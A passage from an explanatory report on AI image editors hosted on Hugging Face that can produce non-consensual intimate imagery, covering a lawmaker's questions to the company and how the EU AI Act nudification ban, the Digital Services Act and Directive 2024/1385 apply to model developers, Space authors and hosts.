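| How many hosted tools has it found that can make NCII? | AI Forensics' scan found several Spaces but gave no total |
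| How many has it removed or otherwise acted against? | AI Forensics did not measure this |
| Has it tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what prevented it? | The company reportedly considers this technically impossible |
| How can someone report a tool that was used to make NCII of them? | In 2025 the company told people to report content on the site or by email |

She also asked for a description and timeline of the company's work on the "gap" and an explanation of who is responsible for preventing misuse. If responsibility isn't clearly divided, each party can assume that another has added a filter.

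The two questions about numbers are most useful together. Removing 20 Spaces, for example, would be a thorough response if Hugging Face had found 25 that could make NCII, but a weak one if it had found 500. Both figures would also depend on how hard the company had looked.

Relying on reports has a weakness, because many victims never see the fake nudes made of them, and those who do usually can't tell which tool was used. The picture need not carry any trace of the Space. A victim could ask a social network to take down a copy posted there, but she could not tell Hugging Face which Space to investigate. A reporting form may therefore work reasonably well for models named after celebrities but hardly at all for ordinary people whose photos someone put through a general editor.

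Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, three weeks after her letter. She asked the company to send its answers to the committee, so they would not automatically become public. The letter was a request for information, and she mentioned no penalty for failing to reply.

She cited the company's own content policy and the foreseeable harm, and did not accuse it of breaking a law. There may have been little American law for her to cite. According to Transformer, as of June 2026, sharing NCII was illegal in the United States and creating it was illegal in some states, but there was no explicit national ban on distributing tools like those Transformer found on Hugging Face. Britain had passed a law against distributing such tools but had not yet brought it into force.

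## Does the EU ban on nudification tools reach Hugging Face?

The ban probably covers many image editors on Hugging Face, but it is much less clear whether it binds Hugging Face itself. It prohibits supplying AI systems that can easily produce NCII unless they have adequate safeguards, and few of the Spaces that AI Forensics reviewed had any safeguards in their code. The ban most clearly covers a company that publishes an unfiltered editor as a Space. Volunteers, model developers and Hugging Face can each argue that it does not cover them. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on these arguments.

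Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusion from their findings. Their report of 28 July is out of date in describing the ban as still awaiting formal adoption by the Council, which represents the EU's national governments. That step remained when Parliament voted on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act* (2026), but the Council adopted the law on 29 June. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) gives 27 July, the day before AI Forensics published, as the date the law entered into force.

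### Which systems does the ban prohibit?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. One concerns AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other concerns systems that make CSAM. Under both, supplying a system is illegal in either of two cases:

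1. The system is intended to make such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

A Space that advertises undressing falls under the first case, and a general image editor can fall under the second. The law firm Orrick interprets the text this way in its summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), as does Köver (2026) in the netzpolitik.org article *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Köver adds that the ban also covers chatbots.

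AI Forensics' model test is relevant to the second case because the seven models that undressed an invented woman would probably have done the same to a photo of a real one. However, one success per model does not show that the result is reproducible, so a regulator would need to repeat the test and run it on the Spaces themselves.

The ban does not cover all the abuse that AI Forensics describes. The law's recitals, which guide its interpretation but are not binding, define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. The ban would therefore not cover a tool that only put women in bikinis or removed a hijab, or many of the pictures Grok made of people in minimal clothing. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge the criticism that the wording is too narrow,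 but call the ban a step forward.

The law also permits edits to an existing intimate picture if they do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. For example, improving the contrast of a nude photograph would not break the ban.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

The law does not prescribe a particular safeguard. Its recitals mention cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recitals, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

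A filter can therefore be adequate without being perfect. Adding the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker to a Space would help, but its known errors might make it inadequate. It is unknown how many failures a regulator would tolerate.

Systems intended for intimate pictures of real people need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A checkbox probably doesn't meet this requirement, because the user ticks it and the person in the photo may never see it. Yet checkboxes and pop-up warnings appear to be the main precaution on the most-visited nudification sites, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation for the news site Indicator.

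### Who is bound, and how large are the fines?

The ban applies to providers and deployers. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Omnibus changed neither definition. The Act binds providers that supply a system in the EU, wherever they are based, according to its text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

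Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photographer who uses an unfiltered editor to remove backgrounds does not break it, even if the editor's provider does.

The ban covers only some of the users who create intimate content of real people without consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that it targets these users, but the Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal, as another annotated version, Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), shows. A man who makes a nudified picture of a colleague for himself is probably not a deployer, though criminal law may still apply to him. If he sells such pictures, he is a deployer.

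The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000.

### One image editor, three parties

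Suppose a company develops a general image-editing model and publishes its files. A volunteer builds a Space around the model without adding a filter, and the Space runs on Hugging Face's servers. A visitor then uploads a photo of a colleague and receives a nude version. It is unclear whether the company, the volunteer or Hugging Face has broken the ban.

#### The model's developer

The main argument for excluding the developer is that the ban applies to AI systems, while the company published only a model. The AI Act's original recitals describe models as components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Omnibus adds that the ban should not prevent providers from developing a system's technical capabilities. On this view, the developer would be responsible for its own app or online service, but not for a Space someone else built.

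The opposing argument is that the legislators had developers in mind. The ban refers to a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities". The recitals discuss open-source releases and list data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, which developers mostly control. If publishing a model could never break the ban, a company could avoid responsibility by leaving someone else to add a simple interface.

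Both arguments are legal opinion. The first fits the wording better, but the second gives a regulator reason to test it, especially if a developer publishes the model with ready-to-run software.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not systems that fall under the bans in Article 5. An open-source licence matters more after release, when people may get round a safeguard. The recitals then require only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. A developer that can fix its own website still cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

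Civil society groups disagree about how far responsibility should extend. According to Köver, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch warns that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver thinks the law addresses this, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result. The ban's wording partly supports this view, since it excludes outcomes that require significant technical modification, but it does not specify whether loading a small add-on, such as a LoRA, counts as significant.

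*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexualised deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, recommends that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models. It also recommends that hosts, app stores and payment companies have duties to prevent abuse.

#### The Space author

The volunteer best fits the definition of a provider because they combined a model with an interface and published the result under their own name. Offering the Space for free doesn't change this. The Space has no filter, so if its model can be used to undress people in images as readily as most of those AI Forensics tested, the Space would meet the conditions of the second case.

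The volunteer's best defence is that they are a hobbyist. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, though not necessarily for money. The ban also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use. But visitors who edit pictures for private purposes are not deployers, so this part of the ban may not apply to the volunteer either.

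A court could reject this defence, for instance because the Space advertises the author's paid work or because Hugging Face supplies it as part of a business. If the court accepted the defence, the ban would not cover some of the Spaces least likely to have professional safeguards. A company that published the same Space to promote its products would have a much weaker case.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face does not fit either role well in this example. It did not build the model or the Space, and it is not named as the Space's developer. It supplies the processors, but the visitor decides what to make. Even if a court treated Hugging Face as a deployer, the company would break the ban only if it used the Space for the purpose of making prohibited material.

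The AI Act has a separate term, distributor, for a business that makes somebody else's system available. That term may describe Hugging Face better, but the ban covers the first supply of a system and its use, not every later step in its distribution. Someone could argue that if the volunteer's upload was not commercial, Hugging Face was the first business to supply the Space. That argument would still have to overcome the definition of a provider, which requires a person or company to supply the system under its own name or trademark.

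According to the recitals, providers who keep control of a system through "a platform or a web interface" may have to monitor misuse. This would apply to an editor that Hugging Face built and published itself, but it does not make every platform a provider of its users' apps.

### What must a host do after a complaint?

Even if the ban does not bind Hugging Face directly, other EU rules could require it to act against a prohibited Space.

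| Law | Whom it binds | What it targets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Providers and deployers | Tools that make NCII or CSAM | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Online services, including hosts | Illegal content from users | Since 17 February 2024 for services in general |
| Directive 2024/1385 | EU countries, which must pass criminal laws | People who publish or threaten to publish NCII | National laws due by 14 June 2027 |

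Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user stores with it, as long as it does not know about the content. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access, or it can lose this protection. The AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A valid notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The host has to confirm receipt if it has the sender's contact details, make a timely and careful decision, and tell the sender the result. If it removes content, it must also tell the affected uploader why. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's data protection law sets a fixed deadline for removal, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the United States and Britain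 now require platforms to remove this kind of imagery within 48 hours.

The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content could include a Space whose supply breaks the AI Act. But a notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The illegality is easy to recognise when a Space offers to undress women. For a general editor, Hugging Face would have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate and whether a volunteer is a provider, so it could reasonably argue that an ordinary complaint does not give it knowledge. A complaint with repeated test results would be much harder to dismiss.

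The Digital Services Act does not require hosts to search everything they store for illegal content, so it does not require Hugging Face to run AI Forensics' capability scan on every Space. The Act's stricter duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

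It is also uncertain how far the protection for hosts extends to Spaces. Storing a volunteer's code is ordinary hosting, but Hugging Face also runs the code and helps generate the images. The EU's Court of Justice has denied similar protection to services whose active role gave them knowledge of, or control over, their users' content. Hugging Face could argue that its servers run every Space automatically and that it does not choose what visitors make.

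### What does Directive 2024/1385 make criminal?

Beyond the ban on tools, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women covers what people do with the pictures. It requires EU countries to criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise threatening to do so in order to coerce someone.

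The EU adopted the directive in May 2024, but it does not create crimes by itself. Member countries have until 14 June 2027 to make their laws comply. Some may already have laws that do, and any country can go further than the directive requires.

This offence does not cover making a picture and keeping it private. It is also debatable whether a picture of someone nude but not in a sexual act depicts "sexually explicit activities". Users of the decoy Spaces would therefore not necessarily have committed this offence if the editors had worked. Requests that targeted children are different, because a 2011 EU directive already requires countries to criminalise producing CSAM, with limited exceptions.

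### What still awaits enforcement?

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. In the example, a national authority would normally be responsible, because different parties made the model and the Space. The AI Office would be responsible instead if one company had developed both and the model counted as general-purpose, or if the Space formed part of a designated very large platform.

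On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It did not name Hugging Face as a recipient. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Its existing guidance on other banned practices is not binding, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

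Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ban was only hours old, so this is weak evidence that enforcement will fail. In a test of ten sites with an AI-generated picture, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This test is more informative about the sites' safeguards.

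At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because the sites advertise undressing, an authority could pursue them without deciding whether Alibaba is responsible. If it pursued an ordinary image editor instead, it would have to answer the harder questions about developers and hosts.

Testing is difficult in either case, because a site could in principle accept pictures of invented people but demand proof of consent for real ones, and a test with an AI-generated picture would not reveal that requirement. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal safe harbour for tests with real pictures that people donate for the purpose.
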